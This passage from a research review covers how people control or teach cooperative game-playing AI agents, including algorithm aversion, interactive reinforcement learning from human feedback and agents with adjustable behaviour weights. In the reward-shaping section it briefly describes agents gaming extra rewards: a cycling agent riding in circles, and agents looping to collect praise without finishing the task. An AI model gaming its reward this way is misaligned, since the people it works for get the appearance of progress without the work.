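The instrumental account doesn't explain this result well. If people wanted to adjust the forecasts because they thought they could improve them, they should have found a limit of 10 points much more attractive than a limit of 2. The informational account doesn't explain it well either, since being allowed to move a forecast by 2 points doesn't show people how the model arrived at it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control and care much less about how much they get. That fits the intrinsic account but doesn't prove it. People may have thought that a small adjustment would be enough to correct the model's most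 obvious mistakes, in which case their motive was instrumental.

Later studies mostly support the finding, but the effect depends on what people can control. *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process and Their Impact on Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that people use an algorithm more if they can adjust its output, but letting them influence its input had only a limited effect. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) replicated the original result only in part. Letting people choose the type of algorithm made them more willing to use it, while letting them choose its input factors did not. Control over both the process and the output worked no better than control over one of them.

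The qualification matters for AI partners. Adjusting a finished forecast is close to final authority, because the person sees the machine's proposal before making the decision. Setting a partner's behaviour before a round begins is more like choosing the algorithm or its inputs, and the evidence for that kind of control is mixed. Unlike a forecasting model, an AI partner in a shared kitchen can also get in the person's way when it does something unexpected.

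### What people will give up to keep a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz ran a cleaner test of the intrinsic account in their economics paper *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). They tried to measure how much people value making a decision themselves, apart from its practical benefits.

Participants worked in pairs. One, the principal, had the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. Effort cost money but made success more likely. The principal could keep this right or pass it to the other participant, the agent. Before finding out what the agent would do, principals stated the minimum effort they would require from the agent to hand over the decision.

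This answer makes two gambles equally attractive to the principal. In one, they keep the decision and choose the project and effort themselves. In the other, they hand it over and the agent puts in exactly the minimum effort. Later in the experiment, principals put a cash value on each gamble, now presented as an ordinary lottery with no decision attached.

On average, the delegation gamble was worth about 17% more than the gamble people got by deciding for themselves. The two should be worth the same if people care only about money and risk. If you value the gamble you get by deciding for yourself at 10 francs, a 17% premium means you would hand over the decision only for a gamble worth at least 11.70 francs, so you are in effect paying 1.70 francs to keep the decision. Better results can't explain this premium, because the cash values already take them into account. A wish to know what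 the agent will do can't explain it either, because the stated minimum fixes the agent's effort.

The premium was also larger when more money was at stake. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that people want more control over a robot when the task is risky, but that result also has an obvious instrumental explanation, which is that people want to prevent an accident.

The experiment gives strong evidence that some people value deciding for its own sake, but it is less clear how far this applies to AI partners. Principals who delegated gave the decision to another person with their own interests, and people may resent that more than leaving a choice to a machine. Delegating also meant giving up the whole decision, whereas someone with a controllable partner decides only how the partner should behave.

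### Workers who let the robot decide

People sometimes give up control voluntarily, so they do not always want as much of it as possible. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had participants fetch parts and build Lego kits with a human assistant and a robot. In one version the participant decided who did which task, in another participants chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest, and in a third the robot assigned everything.

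The robot was better at scheduling than the participants, and they preferred to leave the scheduling to it, as the instrumental account predicts. The result is also consistent with the intrinsic account, because people could value making the decision and still give it up for a large enough gain in efficiency. But it suggests that people on a team with a job to finish can care less about the pleasure of deciding than about having a good schedule.

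The participants gave up leadership, in the sense used by Wheeler and colleagues. The experiment was about who assigns the tasks, and it didn't measure whether people would have liked to control how the robot carried out its own. Someone might gladly let a robot assign their tasks and still want to decide how close it comes to them.

Letting the robot decide also had a drawback. In a follow-up, *Computational Design of Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming That Considers Human Factors* (2017), Gombolay and colleagues found that people knew less about what their teammates were doing when the robot did more of the scheduling. On the informational account, this kind of knowledge is the main benefit of control, so the workers may have given up some of it for speed without noticing.

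### Partners that adapt without being told

If the instrumental account is right, a partner that works out what you want should be about as good as one whose behavior you can set yourself. Two recent studies put adaptive partners in the cooking game and asked people what they thought of these partners.

The agent in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It takes in the current situation and a record of the last five games with its partner, then predicts the action that would best complement the partner. It learned this from 36 pairs of agents. One agent in each pair had its own hidden preferences, such as a strong dislike of picking up dishes, and the other had trained to be its ideal partner. The agent can adjust to a new partner within a few games because the record changes during play, even though the network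 stays fixed.

Thirty-six people each played eight consecutive rounds with this agent and with each of three others. The table shows the average score, at 20 points per soup, and what the participants thought.

| Agent | Score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Chosen as best partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Trained with a deliberately varied population | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
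| Imitates the ideal partners' recorded play | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Trained with partners that have hidden preferences | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

Half of the participants chose the adaptive agent, twice as many as expected by chance. But it also earned the most points, so the choice may have had little to do with adaptation. Participants rated it only slightly more adaptive than the runner-up (3.1 against 2.9), even though adaptation set it apart. Still, people weren't simply rewarding the score. Among the other agents, the imitating agent earned about 10 points more than the one trained with partners that have hidden preferences, yet people rated it clearly worse at collaborating.

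The second study, *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), started from the fact that people adapt too. If both partners keep adjusting to each other, they can end up like two people dodging the same way in a corridor. The researchers first trained a set of agents to adapt to partners with fixed habits, then trained a final agent with those adaptive agents as its partners. Each pair had to make one of three salads. Every salad needed an ingredient from each player, so the pair had to settle on a recipe, and they had to do it without talking.

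The 25 participants played ten games with this agent and ten with an agent built by a rival method, also designed to adapt. They completed 79.6% of the salads with the new agent and 52.0% with the rival (p = 0.024). They also rated the new agent as more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56) and felt less time pressure with it.

The agent's high rating for adaptivity is rather surprising given its behaviour. In tests with software partners that could make every recipe, it committed to a recipe first in about 80% of games, and the partner then usually followed. It had learned to lead because its training partners had learned to wait. If it did the same with people, they may have been praising a partner that chose early and clearly enough for them to fit in with it. That would support the informational account, since an early commitment lets people predict what the partner will do.

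The two studies show that people can like a partner they have no control over if it works well with them. They don't show that people prefer adaptation to control, because none of the agents had settings that people could change. Someone who was happy with the adaptive agent might have been happier with a partner that made the same moves on request.

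## Teaching an agent by feedback, advice and comparison

An adaptive partner has to work out what a person wants from how they play. The person could also tell it, by approving or disapproving of its actions, advising it on its next move, or comparing examples of its behaviour. All of this is "shaping" in the sense that a person's input changes what a reinforcement-learning agent does, but researchers also use the word for a technique with nearly the opposite purpose.

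### Two meanings of shaping

The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where B. F. Skinner used it for rewarding closer and closer approximations of the desired behaviour. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, use it in this sense, but note that in reinforcement learning it more often means adding an extra reward to the one the environment gives.

Extra reward helps when the real reward is rare. An untrained agent may take a very long time to make a soup by accident, so Carroll and colleagues also rewarded their agents for putting onions in the pot. But an agent may collect the extra reward and neglect the task. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes a 1998 example in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a cycling agent for progress towards a goal, and it rode in circles to earn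 that reward repeatedly.

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of extra reward that rules this out. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, summarises it. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which says how promising that state is, and for moving from s to s′ the agent receives an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose that holding an onion has a potential of 10, having empty hands has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. Picking up an onion earns 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9. Putting it down again earns 0.99 × 0 − 10 = −10, which counts for −9.9 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping onions. The intermediate potentials cancel in the same way along any path, so in a game that never ends, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting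 state, whatever the agent does. The extra rewards therefore don't change how policies rank, and the best policy with them is also the best without them.

Some agents learn by estimating, for every action in every state, the reward that will follow. Wiewiora proves that, for these agents, this kind of shaping has the same effect on learning as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates and giving no extra reward. The designer's hints therefore serve as a first guess, which the agent corrects through experience.

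A person who shapes a partner usually wants it to learn a different policy, not to learn the same one faster. If you like delivering the soups, you want your partner to leave them to you even if the team scores less. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so once the agent has learned enough, a preference expressed this way no longer affects its behavior.

### TAMER: predicting approval

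Adding the person's approval directly to the game's reward, without a potential function, gives them more influence but brings back the cycling problem. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that agents which treat human feedback as reward often fall into loops that collect praise without finishing the task.

Knox and Stone went the other way and removed the game's reward altogether. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), repeats three operations at every time step:

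1. The agent reads the person's feedback since the previous step as a number h, positive for approval and negative for disapproval.
2. If h isn't zero, the agent compares it with the approval it had predicted for its last action, and adjusts its predictions to reduce the error.
3. In the new situation s, the agent predicts the approval Ĥ(s, a) for each possible action a and takes the action with the highest prediction.

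Silence changes nothing, since the person may have looked away or may be satisfied already.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent adds up all the rewards it expects in future, whereas a TAMER agent considers only the approval it expects for its next action. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because the person has already thought about the consequences. For example, if your partner fetches a dish while the soup is still cooking, you approve because the soup will soon need one. The agent usually doesn't need to try actions at random either, because repeated disapproval lowers its prediction for one action until another action has a higher one, and the agent then tries that action. However, it may never discover a good action that the person hasn't thought of.

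TAMER's main attraction was speed. In an early version for the puzzle game Tetris, described in *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), agents cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game. The best agents that learned without a human trainer took about ten times as long.

Live feedback is difficult to time because people take a moment to react, 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. The cooking games of Strouse and colleagues ran at about five time steps per second, so a partner would have taken another one to four steps before the approval arrived. TAMER spreads the credit over recent actions, which is reasonable if they all served the same purpose, but less so if the partner handed you an onion and then stepped in your way.

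### COACH: feedback as a comment on current behaviour

TAMER also relies on people judging an action much the same way regardless of how the agent usually behaves. Knox and Stone already suspected that this assumption was wrong, because trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested it with a virtual dog. Online participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, the dog was bad (it walked through the green squares), alright (it avoided them by a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table shows the feedback on the dog's first step in that round.

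| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish the same step when it wasn't. This can cause a TAMER agent to unlearn a good action. If the trainer praises the action less and less because the agent now does it reliably, the feedback the agent predicts for it falls.

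The alternative that MacGlashan and colleagues propose is Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the future reward expected after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the reward expected if the agent just follows its current policy. Suppose that while a soup cooks, your partner can block the serving point (worth 0), wait beside it (worth 5) or fetch a dish (worth 10). If it nearly always blocks the serving point, V is close to 0, so waiting beside it has an advantage of 5 and deserves praise. Once it nearly always fetches a dish, V is close to 10, and waiting has an advantage of −5. Fetching the dish, meanwhile, has dropped from an advantage of 10 to almost 0, so the trainer can stop praising it without doing harm.

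COACH then changes the policy directly. If θ stands for the weights of the policy, f for the feedback and α for the size of the learning step, the update is

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Moving the weights along the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes action a more likely. Positive feedback moves them in that direction, negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves them unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues used a version of this method to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, with the robot making a decision every 33 milliseconds.

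The dog experiment supports the criticism of TAMER better than it supports the advantage function. A dog that repeats its usual detour does neither better nor worse than its policy, so the advantage is 0, yet this dog received the most negative feedback on average. The dogs also followed a script and ignored the participants' feedback, so some of the punishment may reflect irritation at a dog that had not improved after two rounds of training.

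### Policy Shaping: feedback as evidence

A third method reads approval as evidence about which action is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that the person knows the right action but that each signal is correct only with probability C, because of slips and noise. If an action has received Δ more approvals than disapprovals in a given state, the probability that it is right is

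C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If feedback is right 80% of the time and there are three more approvals than disapprovals, this gives 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520, or about 0.98. Each net approval multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so three turn even odds into 64 to 1.

Only the difference Δ matters, so three approvals and no disapprovals give the same 0.98 as thirteen approvals and ten disapprovals. However, a record that mixed should make you doubt that the feedback is 80% reliable.

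The agent also learns from the game's reward. To choose an action, it multiplies the probabilities from its own experience by those from your feedback, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose its experience gives delivering a soup a probability of 0.9 and leaving it to you 0.1, and you have approved three times of leaving it. Your feedback favours leaving by 64 to 1, so the combined odds are 6.4 to 0.9, and the agent leaves the soup to you 88% of the time. If more experience makes it 99.9% sure that delivering earns more reward, it leaves the soup to you only 6% of the time. Policy Shaping therefore suits a teacher who knows how to win the game, but works only temporarily for someone who wants the partner to do something else.

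To see how the methods differ, suppose your partner moves out of your way and you press "approve" once.

| Method | What the approval changes | Does the game's reward still count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding approval to the reward | The total reward the agent expects after moving aside | Yes |
| TAMER | The approval it predicts for moving aside | No |
| COACH | The probability that it moves aside | No |
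| Policy Shaping | The odds that moving aside is the right action (times 4 if C = 0.8) | Yes |

Griffith and colleagues tested their method, Policy Shaping, only with a simulated teacher, in miniature versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger. A score of 0 means the agent earned no more reward than it did learning alone. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Policy Shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.54 and 0.11 for adding the feedback to the reward. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Policy Shaping still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). Real teachers are rarely this consistent, since they misjudge actions, lose interest and mean different things by the same signal.

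### Choosing between two clips

With comparisons, the person doesn't have to put a number on behaviour. In the best-known version, introduced by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, the person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns to assign a reward to each moment so that the preferred clips get higher totals. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives a clip with total reward R a strength of e^R. For totals of 3 and 2, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. If the person picks the second, training narrows the gap between the totals or reverses their order. The agent then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning with the learned reward. Because this reward replaces the game's own, potential-based guarantees don't apply, and the person can teach the agent something that the game's designer never intended.

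Each choice conveys little information, so designers look for ways to collect more choices. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interface that lets people compare groups of clips at once. Ten expert users spent 21 minutes with each interface and expressed 86.7% more preferences with the group interface than with one that showed pairs of clips. The resulting policies were better in seven of ten sessions. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a result at least that favourable would occur about one time in six even if the two interfaces were equally good.

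### What people do when they teach

All these methods depend on what people mean by their signals. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move, pick things up, put them down and use them. Participants could only use the mouse to send her numbers between −1 and 1, either about everything in general or about one object. The learning algorithm ignored this distinction and treated every message as an ordinary reward. All but one participant taught her the task.

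The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people used them to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf in front of her. They probably meant "use this", since no sensible step of the recipe ends there and so there was no good work to praise. But the algorithm credited the reward to whatever had just happened. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) added a separate way to give guidance, and the robot's learning improved significantly on several measures.

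Participants also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average), and most did so even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie's performance justified it. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they gave up on negative messages because she didn't visibly react to them. The dog trainers, by contrast, often punished adequate behaviour. But they had to respond to every step, while Sophie's teachers could stay silent, so the difference may be due as much to the interface as to the teachers.

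People gave Sophie more feedback as training went on, although the researchers had expected them to give less. Several explained that they had realized their messages worked, even if only after a delay. Many participants also tried the messages about single objects early on, but stopped when they decided, correctly, that these made no difference.

### Advice, and whether the agent takes it

Telling an agent what to do is often easier than grading what it did. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment by Krening and Feigh in which advice about actions took less training time than critique. Advice also led to better performance and gave people a better experience.

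How the agent responds to advice matters as well. Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction in Partially Observable Domains*, had novices guide agents through a Minecraft maze with the arrow keys. Part of the maze was hidden from view. Twenty-four people took part in a version without hazards and 30 in a version with water that ended the attempt. Everyone taught four agents:

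- The 1-step agent followed each piece of advice for one step.
- The 5-step agent kept going in that direction for five steps unless new advice arrived.
- The delayed agent stood still for two seconds, then took one step.
- The probabilistic agent followed advice only 60% of the time.

People rated the probabilistic agent worst on every measure, including frustration and perceived intelligence. It also earned less reward than the others, which may explain part of the dislike. But when participants explained their rankings in their own words, they mentioned compliance most often. In the version without hazards, 67% of participants gave it as a reason for frustration.

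The delayed agent is better evidence that people's experience of training an agent doesn't always match its performance. In the maze with water, it took much longer to train than the 1-step agent but caused the least frustration. Srivastava and colleagues think the pause gave people time to decide on the next move. In Krening and Feigh's earlier maze, which was fully visible, people rated the delayed agent worst, so people seem to welcome a pause only when they need time to think.

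This study is more about steering than teaching. The agents were designed to consult the person whenever advice was available, and the ratings mostly concern how promptly and reliably the agents followed it, so someone could be delighted with an agent that had learned nothing by the end.

### What has changed since

In TAMER, COACH and Sophie's lessons, a person watched the agent learn, but several recent user studies have dropped that arrangement. In *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (2025), participants judged recorded clips of an interface adapting itself, giving 8,356 responses in all. Each participant's agent then trained for a million steps over three days before the participant used it. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated clips of simulated robots, and the agents trained afterwards.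 The clips lasted up to 200 steps because people couldn't judge the behaviour properly from 50.

This shift happened because watching an agent learn live takes too long. At one step per second, a person would need more than eleven days without sleep to watch a million steps. Recording the behaviour first and training later uses the person's time much better, but the person no longer sees how the agent responds to feedback, and so can't adjust their methods as Sophie's teachers did.

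*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (online version 2025) still kept people involved live during training, and asked how well the agent complied with their intentions, how well it performed and how stressful it was to train. Its own method came out best. The paper attributes the lower stress to the agent acting without random jitter, which gave people fewer surprises to react to. This hints that predictability matters to teachers too, although the method also differed from the other methods in how it learned.

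*InterPReT* (2026) alternates between teaching and testing. Laypeople taught an agent to drive on a race track by demonstrating and, in one condition, also by giving instructions. They could train as many versions as they liked and test each one from any starting position, which let them find out what their teaching had achieved. None of the feedback methods address this need.

### Teaching while cooking

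A person who shares a task with the agent has a harder job than any of these teachers, because they have their own work to do too. Sophie's teachers sent about three rewards for every four actions she took. A player in the cooking game can't keep up that rate while carrying onions, and a round may last only a minute.

The number of situations also increases the amount of feedback needed. Policy Shaping counts feedback separately for each action in each state, and even a six-by-six Frogger board with four cars had 33,360 states in Griffith and colleagues' test. Approving when your partner passes an onion would not teach it to pass one from the next square along. Methods such as TAMER can generalise from one situation to similar ones, which greatly reduces the feedback needed but makes it harder to know what the agent has learned. After a few approvals it might pass onions more often, pass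 everything more often, or spend more time at the counter.

You could find out only by continuing to play and watching. COACH has a similar problem. Its proof of convergence requires feedback that matches the agent's current policy, and MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to give it. In practice, the trainer guesses the policy from a handful of actions. The policy also changes as the agent learns, so what you learned about your partner in one round may be out of date in the next. Behavior Shaping avoids this by finishing the training before the person arrives and giving them settings to choose from.

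## Agents with settings a person can change

Behavior Shaping trains a single policy that takes as input the agent's view of the kitchen and a few numbers called weights. Each weight scales an extra reward for one behaviour that people have a name for, such as delivering dishes. The weights are random during training, and afterwards a person sets them. The agent doesn't learn while the person plays, so changing a weight only switches it to another way of playing that it has already practised.

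### The reward and the training loop

An ordinary agent in the cooking game tries to maximise the game's own reward R. McDonald and Gonzalez add a term for each of K behaviours, so that the agent's reward for a time step becomes

r′ = R(s, a) + Σₖ ψₖ(s, a | ωₖ),

where s is the state of the kitchen, a is what the two cooks do, and ψₖ is the extra reward for behaviour k, which depends on its weight ωₖ. In the cooking game ψₖ is as simple as it could be. The agent receives ωₖ each time it performs the behaviour and nothing otherwise. The policy becomes π(a | o, ω), which means that the probability of each action depends on the agent's observation o and on its weights.

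Training is a form of self-play. One neural network controls both cooks, but each cook has its own weights:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws new weights for each cook.
2. At each time step, the network receives a cook's observation and that cook's weights, and picks the cook's action. It does this for both cooks.
3. Each cook receives the game's reward plus the extra rewards for its own behaviour.
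4. After 1,000 time steps the episode ends, and the next one starts with new weights.

The same action can earn a high reward under one set of weights and a low reward under another, so the network can only do well in all episodes by taking the weights into account. This lets a person control the agent later by changing the weights.

The random weights also change how a cook's partner behaves from one episode to the next. The cook doesn't see its partner's weights, and it may work beside a copy of itself that delivers everything in one episode and beside one that avoids the serving point in the next. McDonald and Gonzalez argue that this amounts to training with a varied population of partners. Fictitious Co-Play needs dozens of separately trained agents for that, while this method uses a single network.

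### What the weights do to one soup

The kitchen version has three weights: one for delivering a dish, one for putting an onion in the pot, and one for plating (putting the finished soup in a dish). The program draws each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so about two-thirds of the values fall between −1 and 1. These rewards add to the shared reward of 1 per dish.

The extra rewards are private, meaning that each cook earns them only for its own actions. If a cook also earned its delivery reward when its partner delivered, a high weight would make soups more valuable without favoring either cook as the one to deliver them. With private rewards, the delivery weight changes how much the agent gains by delivering a soup itself instead of leaving it to its partner. The table shows what the agent earns when one soup is delivered.

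| Delivery weight | The agent delivers | The partner delivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

At +1 the agent has an incentive to get to the soup first. At 0 it earns the same reward whoever delivers, so it can leave the job to whichever cook is quicker. At −1 the penalty for delivering cancels the shared reward, so the agent gains by leaving the delivery to its partner. But if the partner never comes, the agent loses nothing by delivering the soup itself, and may gain from being able to start the next one.

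Onions have a larger effect because each soup needs three of them. At +1, the agent earns 3 for filling a pot, three times what it gets for the finished dish, even if nobody ever serves the soup. The rules of the game limit the damage, since a full pot takes no more onions until somebody empties it. At −1, an agent that fills the pot alone loses 3 and gets a share in a dish worth 1, so it would be better off making no soup.

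A cook who does everything alone earns 1 + 3ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃ per soup, where ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ are the weights for onions, plating and delivering. The total is 6 when all three weights are +1 and −4 when they are all −1. Unlike potential-based shaping, these extra rewards can change which policy is best.

### Does the agent work well with people?

McDonald and Gonzalez first tested the agent without letting participants see or change its weights, which stayed at 0. Each of the 59 participants, recruited online, compared it with a self-play agent twice in each of the five standard kitchens. This tested whether training with random weights produces a good partner for strangers.

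In four of the five kitchens, teams with the Behavior Shaping agent delivered significantly more dishes, and most participants preferred that agent.

The comparison was fair in one respect, since McDonald and Gonzalez tuned the training parameters for the self-play agent and then used the same values for Behavior Shaping. But the only baseline was self-play, which is weak for play with people. Without a comparison with Fictitious Co-Play or its successors, we don't know whether one network with random weights is as good as a real population of partners. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from variety. An agent with positive weights gets a reward for every onion, which may have made the basic steps of cooking easier to learn, much like the small rewards that Carroll and colleagues used early in training.

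The exception was Forced Coordination, where the left-hand cook has the onions and dishes, and the right-hand cook has the pots and the serving point. There the agent scored no better than self-play, and participants didn't prefer it. McDonald and Gonzalez give two reasons. All three weighted behaviours happen in the right-hand room, so the weights can't vary how the left-hand cook passes things across. The left-hand cook also gets less practice, because its partner sometimes has weights that discourage cooking.

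In this kitchen the right-hand cook does all the weighted work, so a soup earns it 1 + 3ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃. This total has a variance of 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, or a standard deviation of about 3.3. It is therefore negative in about 38% of episodes, when the right-hand cook is better off not making a complete soup. A self-play agent always gains from making a soup, since each one earns it 1.

But the second reason can't apply directly, because in the experiment the person was always the left-hand cook and the agent was on the right. The agent probably lacked practice with a good supplier. In training, its partner on the left was a copy of itself that had learned the job poorly and had no weights to vary how it did the job. McDonald and Gonzalez conclude that the choice of behaviours matters. A weight for putting onions on the shared counter would have been an obvious candidate.

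### Any-Play: styles without names

Behavior Shaping's closest relative, according to McDonald and Gonzalez, is a method for the card game Hanabi. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, train two agents together, a specializer and an accommodator. At the start of each game, the specializer receives a random whole number z between 1 and N, and it can play differently for each number. The accommodator doesn't see the number and has to guess it from the specializer's moves. Both agents receive

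R + λ log q(z | o),

where R is the game's reward, q(z | o) is the probability that the accommodator gives to the correct number, and λ sets how much the guess counts. Suppose there are 16 numbers. If the specializer plays the same way whatever its number, the accommodator can only give each number a probability of 1/16, and the logarithm is −2.8. If every number has its own recognisable style, the probability approaches 1 and the penalty disappears. The pair therefore earns most when the specializer has many distinct styles that all score well.

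However, the numbers have no meaning a person could use. Number 7 might stand for cautious discarding in one training run and for something nobody can describe in another. This doesn't matter for Lucas and Allen's method, because they drop the specializer when training ends and keep only the accommodator, which has learned to cope with many styles. McDonald and Gonzalez, by contrast, keep the agent that has the settings.

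Any-Play improved play with unfamiliar agents. Lucas and Allen paired 128 agents from nine training methods with one another. With agents from other methods, the best of the older methods averaged 13.1 points out of 25, while one of the older methods with Any-Play added averaged 14.2. Adding Any-Play also lowered that method's score with copies of itself from 24.1 to 22.5.

The agents were not tested with people, and how well an agent plays with other software may be a poor guide to how people will rate it. In the same study, agents trained by off-belief learning scored 24.2 with each other but only 5.2 with agents from other methods, the worst of all nine. Yet in the 2025 Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, people gave agents trained by that method some of the highest ratings.

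### Weights from the user

In robotics, a similar idea is called preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), which applies it to humanoid robots, describes the standard form. The agent receives a separate reward for each objective, such as speed or saving energy. A user supplies weights that add up to 1, and the agent maximises the weighted sum of those rewards. As in Behavior Shaping, a single policy takes the weights as input, so the user can change them after training.

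The weights, though, can't be negative, so a user can ignore an objective but can't ask for the opposite. They also have to add up to 1, so giving more weight to one objective takes weight from the others. If serving soup were one of four objectives in the cooking game, a user who put all the weight on onions would leave the agent with no reason to serve anything. Behavior Shaping avoids this by keeping the reward for a dish at 1 whatever the settings. *PCHC* (2026), another method for humanoid robots, similarly keeps the rewards for essential parts of the task in force and applies the user's weights only to the objectives that can be traded off.

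Researchers in this field judge an agent by the range of trade-offs it offers. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and the solutions that no other solution dominates form the Pareto front. A good agent gets close to this front for any weights a user might choose. This measure suits a robot that has to balance speed against energy, but it doesn't show whether changing a weight has the effect the user intended.

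### Play styles for testing games

*Configurable Agent With Reward As Input* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2022) used almost the same training procedure several years before Behavior Shaping. The three researchers, two of them at the game company Ubisoft, wanted an agent that could test a game by playing it as different kinds of players would. Their agent, CARI, plays a turn-based shooter, controlling three heroes against five enemies. It has seven adjustable rewards, including one for stabbing an enemy (from −1 to 3), one for the distance between the heroes (from −3.5 to 3.5) and one for winning (from 0 to 20). As in Behavior Shaping, the program draws new values for each episode and adds them to what the agent observes.

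To get a sniper, the designer sets the reward for stabbing to its minimum and the reward for hitting an enemy with a shot to its maximum. Values in between give mixed styles, which the researchers expect to be closer to how most real players behave. With CARI, the designer trains once and tries different values afterwards. The usual alternative is to train a separate agent for each style and retrain it whenever the designer wants to adjust the rewards.

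CARI's settings suit a professional who knows the game and can try one value after another. *UBCL* (2025) points out that nothing links the reward values to data on how people play, so it's hard to find values that reproduce a particular person's style. To address this problem, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) developed a successor called CARMI, whose inputs describe the desired play relative to how human players play.

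McDonald and Gonzalez's main addition is that the agent shares a task with the person who sets its weights. The weights therefore also determine how much of the work is left for that person, who has about a minute per round to find out what a setting does. This is a good reason to have only a few settings with plain names.

### Coachable agents in commercial games

The most ambitious agents of this kind come from Sony. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the task, such as winning a fight, from the style in which the agent carries it out. Its main formula, like the one for Behavior Shaping, adds a weighted reward for each style to a fixed reward for the task. Some settings are targets, such as the length of a step, rather than weights.

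| Where the agent acts | What a coach can set |
| --- | --- |
| *Horizon Forbidden West*, an adventure game with fights against animal-like machines | 18 weights: close combat, traps, six weapons, seven elemental effects such as fire or frost, and three kinds of machine part to remove |
| *Gran Turismo 7*, a racing game | Overtaking, defending, saving tyres, saving fuel, and how much distance to keep from other cars |
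| A simulated humanoid that walks | Three arm poses, and step lengths from 0.30 to 0.65 metres |

A positive weight encourages a style and a negative one discourages it. A negative weight on saving tyres made the racing agent drift, or deliberately slide through corners. This follows from the formula, since sliding wears out tyres, but a player who chose "discourage" for tyre saving would probably expect only a less careful driver.

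The agents mostly followed their settings. In *Horizon Forbidden West*, Capobianco and colleagues measured a style score, which for most styles is the share of damage the agent inflicts in the requested way. They also trained specialist agents that each learned only one style. The table gives the results for five styles, which they selected because the general agent won relatively few fights using them or had a low style score.

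| Requested style | Style score, general agent | Style score, specialist | Fights won, general agent | Fights won, specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close combat | 0.90 | 0.92 | 83% | 86% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 92% | 95% |
| One particular weapon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 91% |
| Electric shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 99% | 71% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 96% | 65% |

For the first three styles, the adjustable agent's win rate was about 3 percentage points lower than the specialist's. For the last two, the adjustable agent won far more often, and Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles helped it explore the game. The specialist followed the request clearly better only for electric shock.

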